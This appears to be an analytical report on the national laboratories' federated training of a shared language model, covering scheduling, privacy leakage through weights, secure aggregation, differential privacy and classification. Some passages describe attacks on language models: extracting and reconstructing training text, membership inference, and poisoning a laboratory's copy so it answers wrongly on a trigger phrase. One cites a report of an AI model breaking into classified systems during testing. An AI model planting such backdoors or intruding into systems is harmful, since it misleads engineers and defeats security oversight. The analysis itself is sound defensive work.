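Throughout the run, the shared model did better on the full test than any of the four local models. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that it had combined what the sites knew. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the local models were the clients' own copies within the same run. Each started the round from the shared weights and then trained for 40 minutes on one kind of chemistry, which left it less suited to the other kinds. Comparing the shared model with one trained only on Aurora's data from start to finish would better test whether a site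 gains by taking part, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

They report no pooled baseline either, although the chemistry data is public and they could have put it all on one machine. Their results therefore don't show whether pooled training would have reached a lower loss or reached 0.37 sooner.

Argonne's sites had different specialities and very different amounts of text, from 78,000 examples on Polaris to 1.9 million on Aurora, but the shared model still improved in every round. The trilabs' documents probably differ in a similar way, and their runs also start from a trained Llama model and last eight rounds. Argonne's experiment is therefore better evidence that plain averaging can handle such differences than the evenly divided papers are, though it can't show how much is lost.

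### Queues and asynchronous training

Reserving hundreds of nodes on four supercomputers took long negotiations with their operators, and Li and colleagues say this does not scale. Without reservations, each round would have to wait in the ordinary queue. They report that jobs of 64 or more nodes on Polaris have historically had a median wait of more than 100 hours. At that rate, eight rounds would mean more than a month of waiting for about five hours of training.

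The 100-hour figure doesn't apply to the trilabs. Polaris has 560 nodes, so a 64-node job needs more than a tenth of the machine. The trilabs' two smaller models needed one node per site, and even the largest needs only 16, about 1/700 of El Capitan. However, weapons simulations may take priority there, and the smaller machines have less capacity.

Argonne's measurements for small jobs are a better guide. *FedQueue* (Li, Dey and colleagues, 2026) used two nodes on each of the same four machines. The median wait ranged from 8 minutes on Polaris to 17 on Aurora, and the 90th-percentile wait ranged from 20 to 28 minutes across the machines. Waits that long would explain the extra half-hour per round for the trilabs' smallest model, but not the 98 minutes for the next smallest.

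The Argonne researchers used such two-node jobs to compare federated averaging (FedAvg) with methods that handle late results differently. FedAsync mixes each client's weights w_k into the shared weights w on arrival:

w ← (1 − α)w + αw_k

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one client can move the shared model. Clients don't wait for one another, so their results can be out of date. If Aurora starts from version 5 and the other sites update the model three times while it works, its result is merged into version 8 and pulls the model partly back toward version 5.

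FedBuff averages results in batches, which reduces the effect of a single stale result. FedCompass adjusts the number of steps to each machine's speed but does not account for queues.

FedQueue, the method Li, Dey and colleagues proposed, also predicts each site's wait from its recent waits. The server fixes the length of a round, T, and gives each site

training time = T − predicted wait − safety margin

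With 40-minute rounds and a two-minute margin, Polaris would train for about 30 minutes after its median wait, and Aurora for 21. Sites that take more steps use a smaller step size so they don't dominate the average. A result that misses the deadline goes into the next round with reduced weight. In the tests, 12 of 44 results were late, none by more than one round.

All the methods had 17,000 seconds, or 4.7 hours:

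| Method | Time to a loss of 1.0 | Time to a loss of 0.6 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38 min | 158 min | 0.455 |
| FedAsync | 21 min | 185 min | 0.538 |
| FedBuff | 26 min | 155 min | 0.499 |
| FedCompass | 24 min | 121 min | 0.435 |
| FedQueue, 20-minute rounds | 47 min | 120 min | 0.395 |
| FedQueue, 40-minute rounds | 45 min | 89 min | 0.366 |

FedAsync was the fastest at first and the worst at the end. The number of times each machine trained suggests a reason:

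| Machine | Kind of task | Share of the examples | FedAvg | FedAsync | FedBuff | FedCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Reactions | 58% | 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Perlmutter | Converting names and formulas | 36% | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Frontier | Describing molecules | 4% | 10 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Polaris | Predicting properties | 2% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

Aurora had more than half the data but contributed least often under FedAsync and FedBuff. It had long waits, and the researchers initially gave sites with more data more steps per round. Frontier, with 4 percent of the examples, contributed most often.

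FedQueue's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The final losses of the four older methods are the same in both Argonne papers, so the researchers probably reused their earlier runs. They chose similar times of day for the runs, but queues vary, and they seem to have run each method only once. They report an average improvement of 20.5 percent, which matches the average over both versions of FedQueue and all four older methods. FedQueue's final loss was 9 to 16 percent lower than that of FedCompass, the best of the four.

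Kotevska and colleagues also report that FedQueue reached a target accuracy 60 percent faster than the other methods, but that figure applies only to the comparison with FedAsync in a simulation with handwritten digits and very unpredictable queues. FedQueue took 37 percent less time than FedAvg. In another simulation, with photographs divided evenly among the sites, FedQueue took 384 seconds to reach the target and FedAvg took 315. When the sites had different kinds of photographs, FedQueue was the only method to reach the target in time.

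On that evidence, the trilabs would gain little from FedQueue in their runs on the public papers, but it might help with their own documents. It would not solve crashed jobs, because Li, Dey and colleagues don't model failures. The server treats a crashed job the same as a late one, and the crashed job's work is lost. With frequent timeouts on the MI300As, the trilabs would need a way to detect crashes and resubmit the jobs.

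A simpler option is for each laboratory, which runs its own computers, to keep its nodes for the whole run so that its jobs queue only once. For the 8-billion-weight model, this would leave four processors per site idle for up to 13 hours, which matters little on machines of this size. Operators might object to leaving 64 processors per site idle for the largest model.

Some waiting would remain, because one site always finishes last. Kotevska and colleagues found the same problem in health projects that train in the cloud, where there are no batch queues but participants come and go. Those projects do not run short of memory, because the organisers can rent a larger server. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from Department of Energy laboratories, so some of the lessons may apply only to computers run the way those laboratories run theirs.

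### Oak Ridge's 96 clients

Oak Ridge researchers tested federated learning with many more participants, running up to 96 clients at once on Frontier to fine-tune already trained models of three sizes. *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems*, a one-page Department of Energy summary from 2026, reports that accuracy stayed stable when the clients had different data, when some dropped out, and when the researchers added random noise to protect privacy.

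Communication and waiting limited the system more than learning did. Communication overhead rose roughly in line with the number of clients and the size of the model. With only three clients, the trilabs avoid most of the overhead that comes from adding clients, but their largest model has 70 billion weights, so they still face heavy overhead from model size.

The summary mentions no baseline trained on pooled data, and its claim of no accuracy loss seems to mean that accuracy held up as conditions got worse. Its main chart averages results over three training methods and every way of dividing the data, so it could hide a bad failure by one method on very different data.

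All 96 clients ran on one supercomputer, with one operator, one type of processor and a fast internal network. This made the experiment a useful test of the software's limits, but it provides little evidence about connecting Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore. The result on dropouts is also hard to apply to them, because losing one laboratory of three matters far more than losing one client of 96.

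### Photon and pooled training

Sani and colleagues did compare federated with pooled training, and the federated models performed better. With their Photon system, they trained models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch on web text. For the largest, they used four clients with eight H100s each, in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra, and a server in England. The hours in the table assume connections of 10 gigabits per second between the sites for both federated and pooled training.

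| Weights | Perplexity, pooled | Perplexity, federated | Pooled: computing + communication | Federated: computing + communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 23.2 | 20.1 | 6.5 h + 20.2 h | 18.0 h + 0.02 h |
| 3 billion | 18.2 | 15.7 | 16.1 h + 40.5 h | 25.1 h + 0.05 h |
| 7 billion | 16.6 | 13.8 | 50.7 h + 97.2 h | 95.5 h + 0.1 h |

Lower perplexity is better, so the federated model with 7 billion weights beat the pooled one by 17 percent. This is surprising because federated averaging approximates pooled training. Sani and colleagues attribute the gain to small batches combined with high learning rates (large corrections at each step). Averaging several models evens out the errors these settings cause. When they tried small batches in pooled training, the model became unstable unless they also lowered the learning rate.

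The comparison is therefore between two training recipes as well as two ways of arranging the data. The pooled models followed a standard recipe, and better tuning might have closed some of the gap. Charles and colleagues, who used a different form of averaging, found much smaller differences at 2.4 billion weights, one in favour of averaging and another against it. The two studies suggest that averaging need not make a model noticeably worse at the sizes the trilabs have finished training.

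Photon's scores don't suggest that Chandler is better than a pooled model would be. Photon's models started from random weights, so large corrections had no earlier training to undo. The trilabs start from Llama, which is already extensively trained, and large corrections could erase some of what it learned. For this reason, developers usually lower the learning rate when they continue training a finished model. Photon's clients also drew their text at random from one collection, so the scores don't measure what happens when sites have different specialities.

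Sani and colleagues report that, at 7 billion weights, federated training reached the same perplexity as pooled training in 35 percent less time but needed almost twice as much computing. It was faster only because the pooled version spent 97 hours sending corrections over slow connections between sites. This time saving doesn't transfer to the trilabs, because if they could pool their text, they would train on one supercomputer with a fast internal network, where pooled training would be quicker.

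Photon's clients spent only about six minutes of a 96-hour run on communication, although they exchanged weights far more often than the trilabs, which did so eight times. Communication was this quick because the clients kept their GPUs throughout and had fast connections. Unless the trilabs' connections are unusually slow, the 13 extra hours in their run must therefore come mostly from how their sites schedule, start and restart jobs.

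### Comparisons on private data

Two talks at NVIDIA's 2026 conference on federated learning are closer to the trilabs' situation in other respects, though only short abstracts are public. In one, according to NVIDIA's programme, researchers tuned a pretrained image and text model across up to 16 clients and found the results competitive with training on pooled data. Results got slightly worse as they added clients and made the data more uneven. The researchers exchanged only small adapters, whereas the trilabs exchange the whole model.

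The other talk was about five drug companies, including AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, that jointly tuned OpenFold3 on their private data without showing it to each other. OpenFold3 is a public model that predicts the structure of proteins with other molecules bound to them. The abstract reports that the jointly tuned model outperformed the public version and every model in the comparison trained on only one company's data, but it gives no scores.

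The drug companies had no pooled model to compare with, and the trilabs will not have one for their documents either. But each laboratory can train a model on its own text, then test both that model and the shared one on reports held back from training. It could publish the difference in loss without publishing the reports. This difference may be more useful to an engineer at Sandia than a comparison with a pooled model, because the alternative to the shared model is one trained at Sandia alone.

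## What the shared weights can reveal

The laboratories can use a better model only if exchanging its weights doesn't reveal the documents it was trained on. Sandia Lab News wrote that the prototype "proves a shared model is possible while protecting each laboratory's unique data", but the same article lists preventing memorization as future research. So far, the project has shown only that the laboratories can train a shared model without moving their documents.

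The weights can reveal information about the training documents in three main ways. A finished model may repeat passages from its training text. In membership inference, somebody who already has a document works out whether the developers trained on it. In reconstruction, a participant works backwards from one training round's change in the weights to the text that caused it. The trilabs have published no tests of any of these, so the evidence comes from other language models.

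### Text that the finished model repeats

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, ran the experiment closest to the trilabs' set-up. In each of five rounds, three participants made one pass through their own, different sets of medical questions and then averaged their weights. The researchers had mixed clinical records into the training text, and 30 percent of those records appeared ten times. They then gave each finished model the beginning of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

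When the participants trained all the weights, as the trilabs do, the models repeated records at "alarmingly high rates", up from below 0.06 percent before training. Models usually memorized less with federated training than with pooled training, perhaps because averaging dilutes a passage that only one of the three copies has learned.

Repetition greatly increased memorization. In a pooled test, Bossy and colleagues trained a large adapter for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The model completed 0.6 percent of the records that appeared once and 50 percent of those that appeared ten times. Engineers often copy standard paragraphs from one report to another, so the laboratories' archives probably contain many frequently repeated passages.

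Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, also used three clients but found no clear benefit from federated training. They prompted a 3-billion-weight model with the beginnings of one client's texts, then searched the output for the other clients' texts using a plagiarism detector that also counts paraphrases. Depending on the task, 0 to 1.4 percent of prompts produced a match. The rate was highest for dialogue, but there the output matched other clients' texts almost as often as those of the client that supplied the prompt, so many of the matches may be common phrases.

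FedProx, the easiest remedy for client drift, increased memorization in tests. For question answering, it raised the rate of matches with other clients' texts from 0.8 to 2.1 percent. If the trilabs try it on their documents, they should measure memorization as well as loss.

*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Five clients trained models on Chinese legal documents, and one client then recovered up to 56.6 percent of the personal details that only another client had. The client needed about 45 million answers from the model to do this, and most of the details were short items such as names, addresses and birthdays.

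Most of the recovered details probably did not come from federated training. In a similar test, about nine tenths of them could also be recovered from the original model, which had probably already learned from the same public court records. With another model, Hu and colleagues recovered 407 new details after federated training but could no longer recover 405 others. Replacing the known personal details with asterisks before training barely changed the result. They also recovered 23 to 26 percent of the details from two models whose developers had not trained them on Chinese legal text, which is better evidence of a leak.

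Llama's training data can't have included the laboratories' unpublished reports, so if Chandler produced a specific unpublished detail, federated training would be the likely source. The laboratories could measure such leakage by planting invented reports in their own training text and letting colleagues elsewhere try to extract them.

A model could score perfectly on such a test and still reveal protected information, because much of what the laboratories protect is facts. If an engineer asks for a measurement from a Livermore report and the model gives it correctly, the model has revealed it, even if it doesn't repeat the report's wording. The more useful Chandler is for answering questions about unpublished reports, the more of their contents it reveals to users.

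### Telling whether a document was used

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly added one document from each pair to the 50 billion tokens of training text. The official model had trained on the same text without these additions, so it was a nearly ideal comparison.

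Training on a document once made the model assign it a slightly higher probability, but the effect was usually too small to show whether a particular document had been used. When the main test was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unused documents, it correctly flagged only 3.8 percent of used ones. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6 percent after one exposure to 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs.

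A whole collection was much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 percent chance of showing that the researchers had trained on the collection. The trilabs announced that they trained on their own documents, so detecting that would reveal little. But the same kind of test could show whether they used a particular programme's records.

Other studies measure success by the probability that a test ranks a document used in training above one that wasn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, stayed below 0.7 in practical settings with pretrained models of up to 1 billion weights. For fine-tuned models, *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.826. *Powerful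 Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to fine-tuning on less text and passing through it repeatedly.

The trilabs' training resembles fine-tuning in that it makes two passes through a small collection. Each laboratory also has the shared model from before every round. In the first pass, that model has not been trained on the text of the coming round, so it is a good reference for a membership test.

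For weapons documents, this is probably the least serious leak, because anyone who can test a document already has it. It could still help an outsider with a stolen copy of the model, such as a foreign intelligence service checking whether a supposed Los Alamos report it had bought was genuine.

### Who sees which weights

Sandia's server receives each client's weights separately, so Sandia can inspect what Los Alamos and Livermore send. The other two laboratories receive only the average, but each also knows its own weights. If the shares are equal, the average is

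w̄ = (w_S + w_A + w_L)/3

where S, A and L stand for Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore. Los Alamos can therefore calculate

w_S + w_L = 3w̄ − w_A

In the earlier example, a weight was 0.20 at Sandia, 0.26 at Los Alamos and 0.17 at Livermore, and the average was 0.21. Los Alamos can calculate that the other two weights add up to 3 × 0.21 − 0.26 = 0.37, but not what each one is. If there were only two laboratories, each could use the same subtraction to calculate the other's weights exactly. Any two of the three laboratories can also calculate the third's weights if they share their own with each other.

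In swarm learning, if each laboratory is equally likely to do the averaging in any round, each has a 96 percent chance of seeing the others' separate weights at least once in eight rounds.

A laboratory that sees only the sum can sometimes still work out the source. If Los Alamos recovered a passage about fusion lasers, it could guess that the passage came from Livermore. Software may be able to do this too. ProToken, a method listed by the machine-learning conference MLSys, identified the client responsible for generated text with 98.6 percent accuracy on average. The laboratories could use such a method to find out whose document had leaked.

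### Reconstructing text from one round

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, started from the same subtraction. In one test, four other clients had each trained on 32 short sentences from film reviews, and a single participant recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word from their combined update. The researchers removed the effect of each recovered sentence from the update, which made the remaining sentences easier to find. Their best recovery rate was 80.2 percent when the update contained up to four times as many tokens as the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent one token.

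The trilabs' rounds use far more text than these tests did. The biggest test had 65,536 tokens, and recovery fell towards zero as the amount of text increased. A quarter of Sandia's laboratory documents is about 37.5 million tokens, more than 500 times as many. The method also worked much less well on models whose layers have the same basic arrangement as Llama's. With Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model of that kind, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences in the smallest setting.

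Someone who sees a single client's update has an easier task. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the server could tell if a client had trained on a given text. Accuracy was close to 100 percent in most tests, on models of up to 14 billion weights. But those clients sent their updates after one small training step, while a trilab client sends its update after hundreds or thousands of steps. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on rounds that long.

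Reconstructing a report from a full-length round currently looks impractical, but that may change because methods are improving quickly. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier methods on longer passages and larger batches. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failure of existing methods under realistic conditions may understate the risk. Anyone who kept the weights from each round could try again with better methods years later, when some of the weapons information would still be secret.

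Small updates need particular care. NNSA wants to retrain its models frequently, and a laboratory might run a short round whenever it finished a few new reports. Four average-length reports contain about as many tokens as Shrikanth and colleagues' largest test. Waiting until there is more text to train on would be an easy precaution.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the average without seeing any client's weights. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its weight and the other subtracts. Suppose Sandia and Los Alamos choose 0.70, Sandia and Livermore choose 0.40, and Los Alamos and Livermore choose 0.90:

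| Laboratory | True weight | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 0.20 | + 0.70 + 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Los Alamos | 0.26 | − 0.70 + 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Livermore | 0.17 | − 0.40 − 0.90 | −1.13 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

The server divides the sum by three and gets the correct average, 0.21. Real systems first convert the weights to whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

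The clients can generate billions of masks from one short shared key, so the masks add little traffic. The main difficulty arises when a client fails after the others have added their masks, because its masks no longer cancel. The software then needs a recovery procedure, or the laboratories have to repeat the exchange. Bossy and colleagues found that a different method, based on encryption, added negligible computation, but they tested it with adapter training, which reduced the data exchanged by a factor of 130.

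Secure aggregation would put Sandia in the same position as the other two laboratories. It could still use its own weights to calculate the sum of the others', but it could no longer inspect each laboratory's weights separately. The finished model would be the same as without secure aggregation, so it would still contain any text it had memorized.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

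Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The protection that differential privacy gives depends on the value of ε. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, adding a report to the training data makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A membership test that wrongly flags 1 percent of the reports not used in training can then correctly flag at most about 2.7 percent of those that were. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the guarantee rules out very little. Deng and colleagues write that their test remained effective under strong differential privacy, but when ε is 1 and half the reports tested were used in training, no test can be right more than about 73 percent of the time.

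Developers usually obtain the guarantee by clipping and adding noise. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient g for every record and shortens any that is longer than a limit C:

g ← g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. Clipping limits how far one report can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. A larger σ gives a smaller ε but makes the trained model less accurate.

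The guarantee requires both clipping and noise. In Shrikanth and colleagues' tests, clipping alone did not stop reconstruction, but every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery to zero. Stopping one reconstruction method is still weaker evidence of privacy than a small ε, because a later method may work despite the noise.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for the laboratories' documents. Sandia has the equivalent of only about 9,000 reports, and the total noise grows with the number of weights in the model. If C is the maximum length of one report's clipped gradient, the gradients of 1,000 reports add up to at most 1,000C, while noise with σ = 1 in a model with 8 billion weights has a total length of about 89,000C. Noise from different steps partly cancels out, but a small archive allows only a few steps with 1,000 reports each. Calculating a separate gradient for every report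 also takes more time and memory.

The guarantee also applies to individual records, so it is weaker for a fact that appears in several of them, as the most important facts about a weapon probably do. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), for example, defines neighbouring data sets as differing in at most one training sample. If the same measurement appears in ten reports, a guarantee with ε = 1 for one report weakens to ε = 10 for all ten, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

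### Cheaper defences and protected hardware

Removing repeated passages before training takes little work and, judging by the medical records, could prevent much of the memorization. Each laboratory can do this with its own text, but can't see whether another laboratory has the same report. If all three have it, the report changes every copy of the model in the same way, and averaging the copies doesn't dilute the effect. NVIDIA (2025) lists a tool in NVFlare for private set intersection, a method for finding the items that several parties share without revealing the rest. The tool would match identical files more easily than different scans of the same report.

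In experiments by Bossy and colleagues, training adapters instead of the whole model reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they tested medical questions, and they cite earlier work in which models learned less from mathematics and code when only adapters were trained. That could be a serious disadvantage for a model that has to learn from thousands of unfamiliar reports.

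Confidential computing protects weights on the server. The processor encrypts the program's memory and can prove to the clients which program it is running, so even the server's administrators can't read the weights. The laboratories would need hardware that supports this and have to trust its manufacturer. Like secure aggregation, confidential computing leaves the finished model unchanged.

The trilabs are not publicly known to use any of these defences. Carlson mentions only the SSH tunnels, which encrypt the weights on their way to Sandia but not after they arrive. NVFlare also supports differential privacy, confidential computing and homomorphic encryption, which lets a server average the weights while they are still encrypted. The programme of NVIDIA's *FLARE Day* includes a prototype by other NVFlare users for detecting money laundering across banks, which combines secure aggregation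 with differential privacy.

The national laboratories have expertise in this area. AI4S-PPFL, the project behind the Argonne and Oak Ridge experiments, lists several 2026 results on differential privacy and one on membership inference. The trilabs may have defences they haven't described, particularly for classified runs.

### A faulty or compromised laboratory

Plain averaging includes whatever a client sends. If a conversion error at Livermore turned 0.17 into 17, the average in the earlier example would jump from 0.21 to 5.82, and all three laboratories would start the next round from that value. An error this large would ruin the model's output, so the researchers would notice it quickly.

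Deliberate corruption, called poisoning, can be much harder to detect. An intruder could alter a few figures in one laboratory's documents, or train that laboratory's copy of the model to give a wrong answer only when a question contains a certain phrase. The shared model might pass every ordinary test and still give an engineer the wrong tolerance for a part.

Filmore writes in *Decentralized Defense* that one compromised participant can poison a model, but that federated learning introduces safeguards that help detect and isolate such attacks. Filmore, a technology consultant, gives no measurements. Averaging itself has no such safeguard, so the laboratories would have to add one.

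If the server took the middle value instead of the average, it would get 0.26 in the example despite the error. But with three laboratories that have different specialities, the middle value may discard what only one of them has learned. A better check would be for the server to test each laboratory's weights on trusted questions before averaging them, and to reject any that had changed by an unusual amount. The server can't do this if secure aggregation hides the individual weights. Each laboratory could still test the combined model before using it and return to the previous version if it found a problem, but it would not know which laboratory had caused it.

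### How to classify a file of weights

To classify a report, a reviewer compares its statements with official guides that list what is secret. The Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data throughout the government under the Atomic Energy Act. According to its marking handbook (2018), staff need special training and a formal designation before they may classify material using existing guidance. Even these staff cannot review a file of weights this way, because it contains no statements to compare with the guides.

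The cautious solution is to give the weights the highest classification of any document used to train them. One Secret/Restricted Data report would then make the whole model Secret/Restricted Data, along with every later version trained from it. The laboratories could use the model only on classified systems, and staff would have to treat even an answer about ordinary steel as classified until someone had reviewed it. The label would also last, because the federal rules on Restricted Data (eCFR) prohibit the automatic declassification of documents that contain it.

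A lower classification would make the model more useful, but someone would have to show that nobody could extract the secret information. Extraction tests can reveal a leak but can't prove that there is none, because a future user may ask a better question than the testers did. Any Restricted Data in the weights remains classified even if nobody has found it.

Combining the laboratories' knowledge may also bring it under the rules on classification by association or compilation. Suppose one laboratory has a supplier's delivery dates for a part, another knows how many of the parts go into each weapon, and the third knows which weapon uses them. None of these facts need be classified, but together they could reveal how fast NNSA is building that weapon. A model trained at all three laboratories might combine them for any user who asked.

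If the laboratories pooled their documents, a reviewer could look for such combinations before training. Federated learning makes this check harder because no reviewer sees all the text. The laboratories could compare lists of subjects and agree to leave some out, or have reviewers with access to all three collections question the finished model. They have not published how they classify the weights or who decides.

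### Three cleared laboratories under one agency

Most of these experiments assume that the participants are strangers who want one another's secrets. The trilabs all work for NNSA and have agreed to exchange weights, and their staff need clearances for classified work. A Los Alamos researcher who wanted a Livermore report could usually ask for it much more easily than reconstruct it from billions of weights. Reconstruction is therefore a small risk between the laboratories, and secure aggregation may not be worth the trouble while only three take part.

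However, the need-to-know rule still applies to people with clearances. If only people with a need to know everything in the training documents may use Chandler, it will have very few users. If the laboratories let others use it, they need to limit what each person can learn from it, and a single set of weights has no built-in way to do that. A clearance also doesn't entitle an employee to see a supplier's trade secrets.

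A cleared employee can also be a spy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the first atomic bombs. Before Chandler, a thief at one laboratory could take only the files available there. A copy of even the largest model fits on a portable drive and would contain traces of all three laboratories' archives.

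## Classified use and the other ways to get there

NNSA wants to train AI models on classified data, but the laboratories have not announced doing so. In December 2025, Hammond still described this to Sandia Lab News as something the agency "is going to need".

### How close the laboratories are

The runs with published times were unclassified. They used public papers, and one of the machines, Livermore's RZAdams, is in the laboratory's Restricted Zone, an unclassified network.

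Kotevska and colleagues write that the team later used the method on classified machines, including El Capitan, which fits NVIDIA's mention of three classified systems. But a classified machine can also train on unclassified text, which is a sensible way to test new software. Carlson and Kotevska both call the laboratory documents "proprietary", which could mean classified or unclassified. The software has therefore probably run on classified computers, but training on classified text is unconfirmed.

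There is also no public sign that weapons engineers use the model. Sandia National Laboratories still calls it a prototype in its 2026 list of accomplishments. In August, Carlson wrote of "barriers to widespread adoption at the labs" without naming them.

Much of the equipment for a classified version already exists. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer had moved to a classified network and would serve researchers from all the NNSA laboratories, so the sites must have classified connections to one another. Venado has 2,560 chips that each include an NVIDIA GPU, and Livermore has the El Capitan supercomputer. Sandia would also need a classified machine with suitable GPUs, but Carlson doesn't name one.

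Approval is the harder part. Security officials would have to allow a program that runs for days on a login node and sends files that no reviewer can read to another laboratory. Someone would also have to decide how to classify the weights and who may use them.

Maintenance would also be slower, because staff would have to inspect every new version of NVFlare or Torchtitan and carry it in. The team relied on NVIDIA's engineers to fix memory problems, but it wouldn't be able to simply send them error logs from a classified run.

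Files can move from an unclassified network to a classified one much more easily than back. The laboratories could therefore find most of the faults using unclassified documents, then move the trained model to the classified network and continue training it on classified text. They would then have two models to maintain, because nothing learned from the classified text could be moved back to the unclassified network.

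### Four routes to the same documents

Federated training has three alternatives for bringing AI to classified documents. These overlap, since a commercial model can use retrieval and either can run in a classified cloud.

| Route | Exposure of the documents | Main cost | How new documents get in | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training | Files stay put, but the shared weights hold traces of all of them | Preparing text, testing, approvals | At the next training run | May combine knowledge from many reports, but can misremember details |
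| Retrieval | Users see only passages they may read, if the access lists are right | Indexing and access control | Soon after indexing | Precise and easy to check, if the search finds the right passage |
| Shared classified cloud | Many sites' files may be in one system | Rented computing, permission to move files | On upload | Depends on the model running there |
| Commercial model on a classified computer | Only what users or software supply to it | Licence and a large computer | Users or software must supply them | Strong general reasoning, no built-in knowledge of the files |

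For retrieval, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives their text to the model. The model's weights don't change. Sandia's 150 million tokens would make about 300,000 passages of 500 tokens. With 1,000 two-byte numbers per passage, the index would take 600 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

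Secrecy is easier to manage with retrieval than with training. The software can exclude every document the user isn't cleared to read before searching, and it can cite the report an answer came from. If a laboratory withdraws a report, it deletes the passages from the index. To remove a report from Chandler, it would have to go back to weights saved before the model was trained on that report and train again.

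Carlson objects that retrieval is less useful when the laboratories can't easily share their documents, but training a model on those documents doesn't remove the access problem. Suppose a Sandia engineer asks about a test at Livermore. If the engineer is allowed to read the test report, Livermore could run a search service that checks the engineer's permissions and returns the passage, much as ASC's 2023 strategy proposed. If not, a model that gives the answer anyway may violate the need-to-know rule.

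The federated model may help in the cases between these two. An engineer may be allowed to see one fact in a report but not the rest, though a trained model can't reliably separate them. The model is better suited to knowledge that no single passage states, such as what an old abbreviation meant, how designers usually set up a simulation, or which faults tend to occur together. Retrieval finds passages, but a model trained on thousands of reports might learn these patterns.

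Livermore has an example of this kind of specialised training. *AI speeds up fusion target design*, in Nuclear Engineering International, describes ASC-funded work in which an open model was tuned on the documentation of MARBL, a Livermore simulation program. The model turned a hand-drawn fusion capsule and a written request into a complete set of simulation inputs, then ran thousands of variations. The demonstration shows that a tuned open model can do useful laboratory work, but the article includes no comparison with an untuned model that could look up the same documentation.

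#### The classified cloud

NNSA opened its cloud service with Amazon on 30 June 2026. It is the first cloud authorized agency-wide to process Secret/Restricted Data, and NNSA intends it to connect laboratories, production plants and other sites. Its uses include engineering, simulation and data analysis, and NNSA's first Genesis Mission work will run on it.

A shared cloud could make federated training unnecessary. If all three laboratories put their documents there, the team could train one model on all of them without tunnels between laboratories or averaging. But NNSA has not announced a pooled archive. It describes shared tools that maintain "boundaries", which suggests that sites will keep control of their own files. The cloud gives the sites an approved computer they can all reach, but it does not settle who may see which documents. It also cannot hold Top Secret documents under a Secret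 authorization.

The laboratories could combine the two approaches by training in three separate areas of the cloud and exchanging weights inside it. Transfers would be quick, every site could use the same hardware, and a plant could join without buying a supercomputer.

Concentrating files also makes a break-in more damaging. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as telling a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during testing. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. The article doesn't identify the systems, so it isn't evidence about NNSA's cloud in particular, but it is a reason not to treat a classified network as a sufficient defence for concentrated files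 or for a set of weights trained on three archives.

#### Commercial models at Los Alamos

The commercial route is the furthest along. OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado for the three laboratories (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August the model was running on the classified network, for work that includes studying the ageing of plutonium.

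Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on it surprisingly fast. There is no comparable report of demand for Chandler.

Neither side has published the price of the licence. The installation involved moving Venado to the classified network, which cut off unclassified research that had been using the machine. Los Alamos plans two further machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science, and NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

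Sandia chose a cheaper option for less sensitive work. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a private copy of ChatGPT, hosted in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's cloud, that staff can use with certain kinds of sensitive information. It doesn't learn from their questions, which protects the information but also means that an engineer's corrections won't improve later answers.

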